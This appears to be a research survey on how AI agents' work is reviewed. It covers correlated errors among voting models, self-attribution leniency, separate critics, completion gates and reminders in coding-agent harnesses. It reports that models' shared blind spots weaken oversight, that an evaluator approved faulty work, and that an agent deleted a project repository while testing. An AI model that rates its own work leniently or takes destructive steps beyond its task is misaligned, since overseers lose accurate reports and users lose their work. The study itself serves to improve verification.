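Voting over five independent samples raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. If the model fails only when it misreads the question, and all five samples share any misreading, the vote is right 60% of the time, the same as a single sample. The vote is also more misleading, because it is always unanimous and still wrong 40% of the time, whereas a unanimous vote of independent samples would be wrong only about 12% of the time.

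Most real cases lie in between, and a test with only a few votes may not reveal the difference. Suppose a model always misreads the same 30% of questions and is right 86% of the time on the rest, so that one sample is right about 60% of the time. A majority vote of five samples raises this to 68%, the same as for independent samples that are each right 60% of the time. But with 101 votes, the independent samples would reach about 98%, while this model can never exceed 70%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that a shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

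*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this reasoning to repeated samples from one model. It found that the samples for any given problem were almost independent of each other. But because they all come from the same model, the answer that model gives most often wins the vote, usually within a few dozen samples, whether or not it is right.

### Asking the same person twice

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. When the second guess came straight after the first, averaging the two gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of averaging with someone else's guess. When it came three weeks later, averaging gave roughly a third.

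A simple model of error explains the shortfall. Suppose a mistaken belief shifts a person's guesses by 8 points, and the guesses also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average squared error is 8² + 6² = 100. Averaging two independent guesses by the same person halves only the random part, which leaves 64 + 18 = 82. Averaging with a second person, whose errors are equally large but unrelated, halves both parts and leaves 50. Asking the same person again therefore reduces the squared error by about a third as much as asking someone else. The reduction is smaller if the person remembers the first guess and repeats some of its random error, which is probably why the delay helped.

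Herzog and Hertwig (2009) got a more independent second guess without a delay. They asked people to date historical events, then told some of them to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again on that basis. This instruction resembles "consider the opposite". Averaging the two guesses helped the people who received it more than it helped those who simply guessed again, and brought roughly half the gain of averaging with another person's guess.

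Both experiments made the second guess more independent, but another person's guess still helped more. For a model, starting a new conversation is like a very long delay between guesses. The comparison is limited because averaging two wrong guesses at a number can still give a useful estimate, but two versions of a program can't be averaged.

### Errors that come from the model's own context

In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models made more mistakes when their own earlier answers contained mistakes, probably because a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them. This problem is separate from the length of the record. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

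Telling the models to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem, and voting among several samples gave only a marginal gain in a related test. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect. The unaffected reasoning models seem to have done something similar on their own, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. An agent usually can't discard its history this way, because later steps depend on what earlier ones found, but a reviewer needs much less of that history.

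### Reviewing in a new session

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's own context also makes it too lenient. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct, and the projects' tests showed which ones worked. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, as though a user had supplied it, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when a model rated its patch in the same reply as it wrote it, and to 0.92 when it did so in a later turn. The models mainly overrated patches that failed.

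Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. In the correctness test, models also judged accurately when the researchers placed another model's patch in the models' earlier turns. Models were lenient mainly when they had written the patch and the conversation presented it as their own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing model on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will review its own work. The patches took only one step to write, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is over an agent's long run.

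A second experiment found a smaller benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each. The same model then looked for the errors in different contexts. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that matched one:

| Review by the same model | F1 |
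|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review after the first | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old one. Its small lead over a single review in the old session could be due to chance. Song originally reported a significant lead over the single review too, but later excluded one set of same-session reviews. Most of the findings in that set appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. The reviews also differed in language, with the new-session ones mostly in English and the same-session ones in Korean.

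The two experiments may disagree because of how Song planted the errors. The model added them in separate sessions, so a reviewer in the original session was looking for errors it had not made there. Khullar and colleagues found little or no leniency in their comparable tests with other models' patches. The tasks also differed. Song's reviewers had to locate each fault, while Khullar and colleagues used an overall rating, which shows whether a model will call its own work wrong.

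In *DeepPresenter*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an agent that makes slides. They wanted example runs for training a smaller model, and worried that an agent reviewing its slides in the context where it had made them would justify them instead of checking them. So a critic in an isolated context reviewed the rendered slides and the files behind them. The critic described any defects and how to fix them, and the software added this text to the agent's context as if it were the agent's own thought. The agent and the critic both ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

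On the same 300 runs, the isolated critic reported 308 layout defects, such as overlapping elements, while the agent reported 212 when checking its own slides. The critic also reported 101 rendering defects, such as blank slides, compared with the agent's 43. Zheng and colleagues did not report how many of these defects were real, so some of the difference may be false alarms. But the additional criticism seems to have been useful. Training a small model on runs without the critic raised its average quality score from 3.82 to 3.94 out of 5, while training it on runs with the critic raised the score to 4.02.

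Zheng and colleagues left the critic out of the finished system because it adds overhead and because the agent's changes did not always match the criticism. They could discard mismatched runs while preparing the training data. In live use, an independent reviewer helps little if the agent does not act on its findings.

### How different another model is

A different model should help catch errors that come from the first model's training, provided it does not make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the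 same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A more capable reviewer knows more, but it may miss the same errors that a more capable agent makes, so better models won't necessarily be better at reviewing each other.

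The effect on voting can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. For human annotators, the same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 votes.

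People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But models also share errors on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

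Other panels may do better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten model judges. By the formula, the ten are worth about three and a half independent votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

A second model may still be useful as a reviewer despite these figures. The rates of agreement cover only questions that both models get wrong, and a review can help most when only one of them is wrong. A model that alone has the correct answer can also be outvoted, but as a reviewer it can explain what is wrong with the other answers.

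*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested different models as reviewers on the same 150 planted errors. In the first set of reviews, Claude in a new session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, or 57%, while two reviews by Claude together found 64, or 43%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently of each other, they would have found about 96 between them, so GPT-5.4 tended to miss some of the same errors as Claude.

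Much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces of work where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude's first set of reviews was also unusually good, as its later sets found only 37 and 29 errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from another company, scored no higher than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work in a new session. So using a different model does not make up for a weak reviewer, at least when the reviewer sees only the text.

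The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. Every reviewer from another company did better than Claude on the tutorials, while Claude in a new session did best on code. In at least 136 cases, the other models wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because their training had not covered it.

Company names are a poor guide to which models differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a measure based on text compression. They had 38 models answer open-ended prompts, then measured how much space a program saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. The saving is larger when the answers have more patterns in common. Pairs with fewer common patterns, after an adjustment for the characters they used, shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.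 Excess agreement in error was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. The relationship was modest for any given pair, so the measure could help a developer choose candidates but not replace a test on the actual task.

### A preference for familiar work

Models also tend to favour their own output, which is called self-preference. According to earlier research summarised by Khullar and colleagues, GPT-4 can recognise text it has written, and this ability is linked to a preference for that text. One explanation is that models give higher ratings to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is.

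A new conversation may not remove this preference, because the text is still familiar to the model. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, by contrast, depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation. Using a different model should help, but less if the two models are closely related. Research in the same summary found that models also favour output from their own model family, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

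Some of this bias may occur without any preference for familiar text. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The judge model overrated less accurate models, especially ones from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A strong model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so a fair test for bias needs an outside standard of quality.

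### A related critic with its own evidence

A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots can still find errors if it gathers new evidence. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* with DeepVerifier, a system that checks the answers of web research agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did both the research and the checking.

DeepVerifier summarises the agent's run, listing each source and what the agent took from it. It compares this summary with a list of common failures, such as relying on a secondary source, and writes up to three questions about the weakest points. A question might be whether a particular page supports a particular claim. A second agent looks up the answers on the web, and a judge then scores the original answer from 1 to 4.

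Wan and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One wrote the questions but did not look anything up. The other could search the web but received the whole task to verify at once, without specific questions. Their percentages correspond to these counts for 42 wrong answers and 48 right ones:

| Version | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions and web searches | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 |
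| Specific questions only | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 |
| Web searches only | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 |

Without searches, the checker caught obvious failures but accepted most wrong answers. With searches but no specific questions, it tended to redo the whole task and repeat the agent's mistakes, which is consistent with a shared blind spot. The specific questions helped because they directed the checker to evidence that could contradict the agent's answer, instead of leaving it to repeat the agent's approach.

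The full system was also more likely to reject a right answer, which made its feedback less useful when the agent tried again. On the complete set of GAIA tasks, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round and then fell slightly. In later rounds, the agent had fewer errors left to correct, while the checker kept rejecting some right answers.

These results are stronger evidence for using a related critic than for using a weaker one. When GPT-4.1, which solved fewer of the tasks, replaced Claude as the underlying model, the best gain was only three points. Writing a revealing question and interpreting the answer also take skill. But some checks, such as looking in the repository for the misplaced website, take much less skill than the agent's original work.

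A critic's own tests can share the agent's assumptions too. In the regex-log task, a critic with the agent's habit of putting the address before the date might have written 40 more tests in that order and approved the pattern.

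## Reminders, completion gates and separate critics compared in coding agents

A harness can remind an agent to check its work, send it back when it tries to finish, or hand the result to another model. Zhang and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same coding tasks, so their results partly separate the effects of the trigger, the timing and the reviewer. They compared 17 designs across seven models on selected tasks from two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs, such as configuring a server, and SWE-bench Verified uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Programs grade the results on both benchmarks.

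The designs fall into four groups. Initial instructions tell the agent to run what it builds instead of just rereading it. Reminders repeat this advice during the run. Completion gates and separate critics both act when the agent tries to finish. The critic, always Qwen3.7-Plus, returns any objections to the agent and lets it revise once.

The table shows the lowest and highest average gain in each group, in percentage points, and the cost relative to a run with no added check. It divides the completion gates into those that prompt a check and those that reject the work outright.

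| Type of check | Designs | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | 3 | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Gates that ask for a check | 5 | 0.7 to 4.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.13× (early recheck) | 1.20× (early recheck) |
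| Gates that reject the work | 3 | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic | 4 | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

On Terminal-Bench, the weakest critic design did about as well as the best of the 13 other designs. On SWE-bench, the two groups' results overlap, and the critics' main advantage is lower cost.

### How much one solved trial counts

The samples are small enough that a few lucky runs can affect the results. Each model was supposed to try every task three times under each design. The published changes are multiples of about 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.15 on SWE-bench, which implies 84 and 87 trials per model (75 on Terminal-Bench for Qwen3.8-Max). One more solved trial therefore raises a model's score by over a point and the seven-model average by about 0.17 points.

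If every trial had a 50% chance of success, the difference between two equally good designs would have a standard deviation of about 8 points for a single model and 3 points for the average across models. Real tasks are more predictable, so the true figures are lower. Even so, a 5-point gain for one model or a 1-point gap between two averages is weak evidence by itself that one design is better.

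The designs also share a baseline, so if a model's unassisted runs scored low by chance, every design would look better than it is. Both Qwen models gained on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so on SWE-bench. Any prompt to check may help these models, or their baselines may have been a little low.

The choice of tasks may have added to this. Zhang and colleagues wanted a mix of easy and hard tasks. On SWE-bench, they adjusted the set after seeing how the unassisted agents did, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. If the same runs served as the baseline, some of the failures would have been bad luck, and a second attempt would have done better even without a check.

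### Reminders on a timer and after edits

Two of the reminders differ only in their trigger, and the choice of trigger made no measurable difference. One arrives after every third turn once the agent has made its first edit, and the other arrives after each edit. The periodic reminder raised scores by 3.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.1 on SWE-bench, and the after-edit reminder raised them by 3.5 and 3.6. That is 41 more solved trials for the periodic reminder and 42 more for the other, out of nearly 1,200.

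This comparison leaves out some important cases. Both reminders start only after the agent's first edit, so neither would have arrived in time for the mistake at step 2 of the website run. Both stop after four messages, and most runs that received any reminder reached that limit. An agent that makes four quick edits early on gets none for the rest of its work.

A third design sent the after-edit reminder as a message from the user, without the label that marked the other two as automated. The gain rose to 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench but disappeared on SWE-bench, where the average fell by 0.3 points. Initial instructions worked better on both benchmarks in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's request. These results don't support a general rule about who reminders and instructions should appear to come from.

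Agents that received reminders wrote 14% to 25% less text on Terminal-Bench and 7% to 10% less on SWE-bench, possibly because early checks saved them some later debugging.

Zhang and colleagues describe one success that shows how hard it is to credit a reminder with a particular result. Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a web server with a custom log. It wrote a plan and stopped when run without reminders, but with them it finished the job, tested the server's responses and passed. In the run with reminders, however, it had already begun writing the configuration when the first one arrived, so the two runs had diverged before the reminder could have any effect.

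### Gates at the end of a run

A completion gate acts when the agent ends a turn without using a tool, which the harness treats as an attempt to finish. The gate sends one message and accepts the agent's next attempt. The harness in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) does the same, so it doesn't request verification repeatedly.

The eight gates differ in their message, its apparent sender and its timing:

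| Message | Apparent sender | Timing | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread your changes | Automated | At completion | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Run and check your work | Automated | At completion | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Run and check your work | System | At completion | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Run and recheck your work | User | At completion | +4.1 | −0.3 |
| Run and recheck your work | User | Early | +4.8 | +4.1 |
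| The task is not complete | Automated | At completion | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| The task is not complete | User | At completion | +2.1 | +4.1 |
| The task is not complete | User | Early | +6.0 | +6.2 |

Asking agents to reread their changes achieved almost nothing, as the research on self-review without new evidence would predict. Telling them that the task was incomplete worked better, particularly on SWE-bench. This gave them no more information about the fault, but it did make them work harder. After a rejection from the "user" on Terminal-Bench, agents took a median of 12 to 19 further steps, depending on the model, and changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. After a request to reread, they took a median of four to six further steps and changed files in 38% to 66% of runs. The extra work explains the cost of these gates and also exposes good solutions to unnecessary changes.

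The early gates did better than their late versions in all four comparisons. For rejection, the gain rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. An early gate also acts once the agent has used 80% of its time, even if the agent has not tried to finish. Both versions treat an agent that finishes before then the same way.

The early version therefore mainly helps slow runs. With the late version, only 57% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs and 52% of Kimi-K2.7-Code's reached the gate on Terminal-Bench, presumably because many of the others ran out of time. V4-Pro gained 3.6 points from late rejection and 17.9 from early rejection. This difference accounts for 12 of the 23 extra trials the early version solved across all models. The result is good evidence for leaving time to repair the work, but it provides little evidence on whether a check halfway through a run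 works better than one at the end, because no gate acted that early.

Two runs of the task git-multibranch show how a check can cause a failure. The agent must set up a server that publishes a web page for each of two branches of a project whenever somebody uploads a change. Kimi-K2.7-Code, prompted by an early gate to recheck its work, tested the server by uploading pages with added text. It left that text in place and failed the task. In the other run, Qwen3.7-Max had received only an initial instruction to test its work. It deleted the project's repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages. It tried to rebuild what it had deleted, but it also failed the task. Both models passed in their runs without the added check.

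Agents that test their own work can usually edit it, because the task requires them to. The separate critics didn't need to edit the work, and they had to keep their test files in a temporary directory.

### What a separate critic adds

The gates that reject the work are the best comparison for the critics, because both act when the agent tries to finish. Their messages are also similar. When a critic objects, the agent gets a message that a verification pass has found the task incomplete, with a list of the unmet requirements. Unlike these gates, the critic looks for faults first and can approve the work if it finds none.

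On Terminal-Bench, late rejection gained 2.1 or 4.0 points, depending on who the rejection appeared to come from, while the critics gained 5.9 to 9.5. On SWE-bench, early rejection gained 6.2 points (38 extra solved trials), close to the best critic design's 6.6 (40 extra trials). But early rejection cost about 50% more than an unassisted run, while the critics cost at most 4% more.

Much of the critics' gain on SWE-bench came from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points with a critic but by only 3.4 with early rejection. Without Kimi, the critics' average gains fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points, while early rejection gains 6.7. For the other six models on that benchmark, the best self-check beat every critic, although at a much higher cost. On Terminal-Bench, three of the four critics helped Kimi, but only two of the 13 self-checking designs did, by one trial each.

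The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a separate reviewer. The critic always ran on a different model from the agent, started in a fresh context, and followed much longer instructions to draw up a weighted checklist and test every requirement. Zhang and colleagues did not give those instructions to the working agent or try each model as its own critic. The extra gain could come from any of these differences, or from the critic approving good work instead of reopening all of it.

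In one example, a critic's own test found an error that the agent's tests had missed. Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a program in Python from COBOL, an old business language. Its version matched the original on the valid and invalid transactions it tried. But when the critic tried a payment larger than the account balance, the Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL program leaves out, which made the record one character too long. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed. In another task, a critic correctly found that cancelled jobs were not cleaning up after themselves, but the agent ran out of time before it could repair the fault.

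The critic's low relative cost depends partly on the price of the agent's model. At the study's rates, text from the critic costs less than a quarter as much as text from Qwen3.7-Max, but four times as much as text from DeepSeek V4-Flash.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five of these designs, and two more in which a critic had to view the product, on 18 visual tasks such as building a playable game or an interactive chart. Human raters compared each product with one made without the added check, and did not know which was which. Each design's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. Initial instructions and reminders both scored −3.2, an early gate scored +2.7, and the critics scored between +13.2 and +23.8. One model, Qwen3.8-Max, again had a large influence. It scored between +71 and +92 with a critic, and excluding it lowers the critics' averages to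 roughly +4 to +13. The critics still did better than the self-checks, which is plausible for products that an agent has to look at and use before judging them.

### What the critic reads

Zhang and colleagues varied both the critic's evidence and its starting point. Some critics received only the task and the agent's changes, while others also received the whole run, including the agent's reasoning. Within each group, some began from the task's requirements. Others also treated each of the agent's claims and assumptions as something to disprove. The gains were:

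| The critic receives | Starting point | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Task alone | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | Task and the agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Whole run | Task alone | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Whole run | Task and the agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Critics that saw the agent's whole run did better on Terminal-Bench than those that saw only its changes, though they should have done worse if reading the agent's reasoning made them adopt its mistakes. Results on SWE-bench were mixed. The record of the run may help on command-line tasks because these often change things that a list of edited files doesn't show, such as which programs are running, and the critic can use the record to see where to look. On the visual tasks, where a critic can judge the product directly, those that saw only the changes did better.

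The differences between the critic's starting points are too small to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, claim-guided review of the changes gained a point less than task-first review. Its final accuracy was still slightly higher, at 62.7% against 62.0%, because its baseline was 56.8% instead of 55.1%. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes, partly because reading the whole run raises the critic's cost by 29% to 43%.

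### More rounds or more critics

A harness can have a critic review the work again after each revision, or ask several critics to review it before the agent revises anything. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Terminal-Bench, with critics that saw the changes and examined the agent's claims:

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
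| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

The second round brought most of the benefit of repeated review. In the basic design, nobody checks the agent's revision, so the second round is the first chance to notice that a repair has failed or broken something else. With the second round, Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, but Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

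Four critics did almost as well as four rounds for about a fifth less money, because the agent dealt with all the objections in one revision. However, a single objection sends the work back, so if each critic wrongly objected to 10% of good solutions, independently of the others, four critics would send back 34% of them. The four ran on the same model, so they probably made some of the same mistakes, which would reduce both their combined false alarms and the benefit of adding more critics.

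### Reviews at set intervals

None of the 17 designs had a separate critic review unfinished work. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such a critic on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every five or ten steps, the critic read the task, its own earlier feedback and as much of the run as would fit in its context. It looked for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, then either gave a sentence or two of general guidance or reported that the agent was on track.

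They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for this role. It first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, and then learned from pairs of its own critiques, one good and one bad, that Opus had picked out. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained small critic | Trained small critic | Claude Opus 4.6 as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 26.8 |
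| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 38.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | – |

All the critics interrupted at regular intervals, so the large differences between them must come mostly from their feedback. An untrained critic helped four of the agents by less than four points and harmed one. Gandhi and colleagues examined a slightly larger untrained critic, Qwen3-8B, more closely. In 330 of the 354 cases where it reported an error, it cited inadequate verification and typically recommended running a test. This feedback is close to a generic reminder, and the critic added only about one point for each of the two agents tested with it.

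Part of the trained critic's benefit came from getting agents to submit their work rather than from finding mistakes. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in only 36% of runs without a critic and in 79% with one. The critic had instructions to recommend, after step 100 of 150, that the agent submit any useful work before time ran out. GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini nearly always submitted something anyway, so their gains of 14.4 and 9.2 points are better evidence that the guidance improved the work.

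Gandhi and colleagues report only the better result from the five-step and ten-step intervals for each combination of agent and critic. This slightly favours the critics over the single unassisted run, and readers cannot tell from the table which interval is better.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, detailed instructions raised Qwen3-32B's success rate to 40.6%, compared with 26.8% for general guidance. But the agent often copied from the critic when given detailed instructions. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks with a review every five steps, over 30% of the lines in the final solution came straight from the critic, compared with one task under general guidance. When a critic is much stronger than the agent, a higher score may mean only that the critic did the work. Small critics trained to give general guidance did about a point better than those trained to give detailed instructions, perhaps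 because small models are more likely to get details wrong.

### Intervals, events and silence

If reviews happen only at fixed intervals, an agent can repeat a failing command several times before the next review. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by the agent's behaviour. A critic reviews the run every five turns, or every ten on the longest tasks. It also does so when the agent repeats itself, meets several errors in a row, goes six actions without a successful edit, or tries to finish. The critic has access only to the record of the run and cannot execute anything itself.

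Most of these reviews end without a message. When the critic finds a fault, it must cite evidence, propose the smallest correction and state how to tell when the problem is gone. A second call to the same model then audits the proposal and can block it. Only one correction can be open at a time, and the critic follows it up until evidence shows that the agent has solved the problem.

In one run, a review partway through the task corrected a failing search. The agent had to find the code that tracks network connections, but its search command used an option that the installed search program did not support. The program reported this once, but the agent then suppressed the error messages and kept getting empty results, which misled it much as silence had misled the agent in the website run. After about 20 turns, the critic explained why the results were empty and supplied a command that worked.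 The agent found the code on its next turn and went on to pass. All three runs without a critic failed before editing the right code, so a review at completion could have come too late.

Mei and colleagues compared their system with four others, using Qwen3.8-27B as the agent and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic. Two of the others reviewed on the same schedule as Opera, and two judged the work only when the agent tried to finish or went idle after its last edit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over repeated runs:

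| System | When it reviews | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | Never | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| SWE-PRM | Throughout | 68.9 | 77.7 | 36.6 |
| SWE-Search | Throughout | 70.0 | 77.3 | 38.6 |
| LLM-as-verifier | When the work seems ready | 71.2 | 78.7 | 38.9 |
| Agentic Rubrics | When the work seems ready | 71.9 | 78.3 | 39.5 |
| Opera | Throughout | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |
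| Opera without audits | Throughout | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |

Agentic Rubrics achieved at least three-quarters of Opera's gain on every benchmark without reviewing the agent's early work. Both Agentic Rubrics and LLM-as-verifier also averaged higher than the two rival systems that reviewed throughout. Scores varied by several points between repeated runs, and the systems differ in more than timing, so the exact order is uncertain. But the results give little reason to think that frequent review is better in itself. Without the audits, Opera kept only a third of its gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE, which suggests that a critic making frequent reviews needs a way to withhold doubtful advice.

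The experiment doesn't separate periodic reviews from those triggered by events, so it can't show which kind produced the useful findings. In an analysis of four agents, the stronger ones rescued more runs that would have failed, but they also spoiled more that would have succeeded. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act more readily on advice, good or bad.

Using each agent's own model as the critic raised the DeepSWE success rates of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each. A second model is therefore not always necessary when the harness schedules the criticism, filters it and follows it up, although the extra computation may explain some of the gain. The weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, solved nothing on DeepSWE with any critic. On the other benchmarks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

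### How Anthropic and OpenAI place reviews

Anthropic describes a harness that builds whole applications with a planner, a builder and an evaluator, all initially running on Claude Opus 4.5. The builder added one feature at a time. Before each stage, it agreed with the evaluator on how to test the result, with 27 criteria for one stage. Afterwards, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would. If any score fell below a set threshold, the work went back to the builder with detailed feedback.

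In a trial with a program for making video games, a single agent produced a game that did not respond to the player. The full harness produced one that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into a much more ambitious design, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the evaluator.

In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times. Anthropic still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

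When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the stages and moved the evaluator to a single review at the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with the parts of a build at the limit of the model's ability. The break-even rule predicts this pattern when an agent's failure rate falls.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI spent five months building a product in which the coding agent Codex wrote every line. The engineers instruct Codex to review its own changes, request reviews from other agents, and keep revising until all of those reviewers are satisfied. People may review a change but don't have to. Because the engineers decided in advance that every change should go through this process, the reviews don't depend on whether Codex has doubts.

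The team lets few checks block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more work than people can inspect, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces less. The policy also requires that mistakes can be corrected later, which is often true of an internal product but much less true of an agent that sends payments.

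Codex also copies patterns already in the code, including poor ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up the results. They then wrote a set of rules and scheduled background agents to scan the whole project regularly for violations and propose repairs. Most of these repairs take a person less than a minute to review. Lopopolo's account shows that a team can work this way, but it includes no error rates or comparison with a project run differently, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes each kind of review catches.
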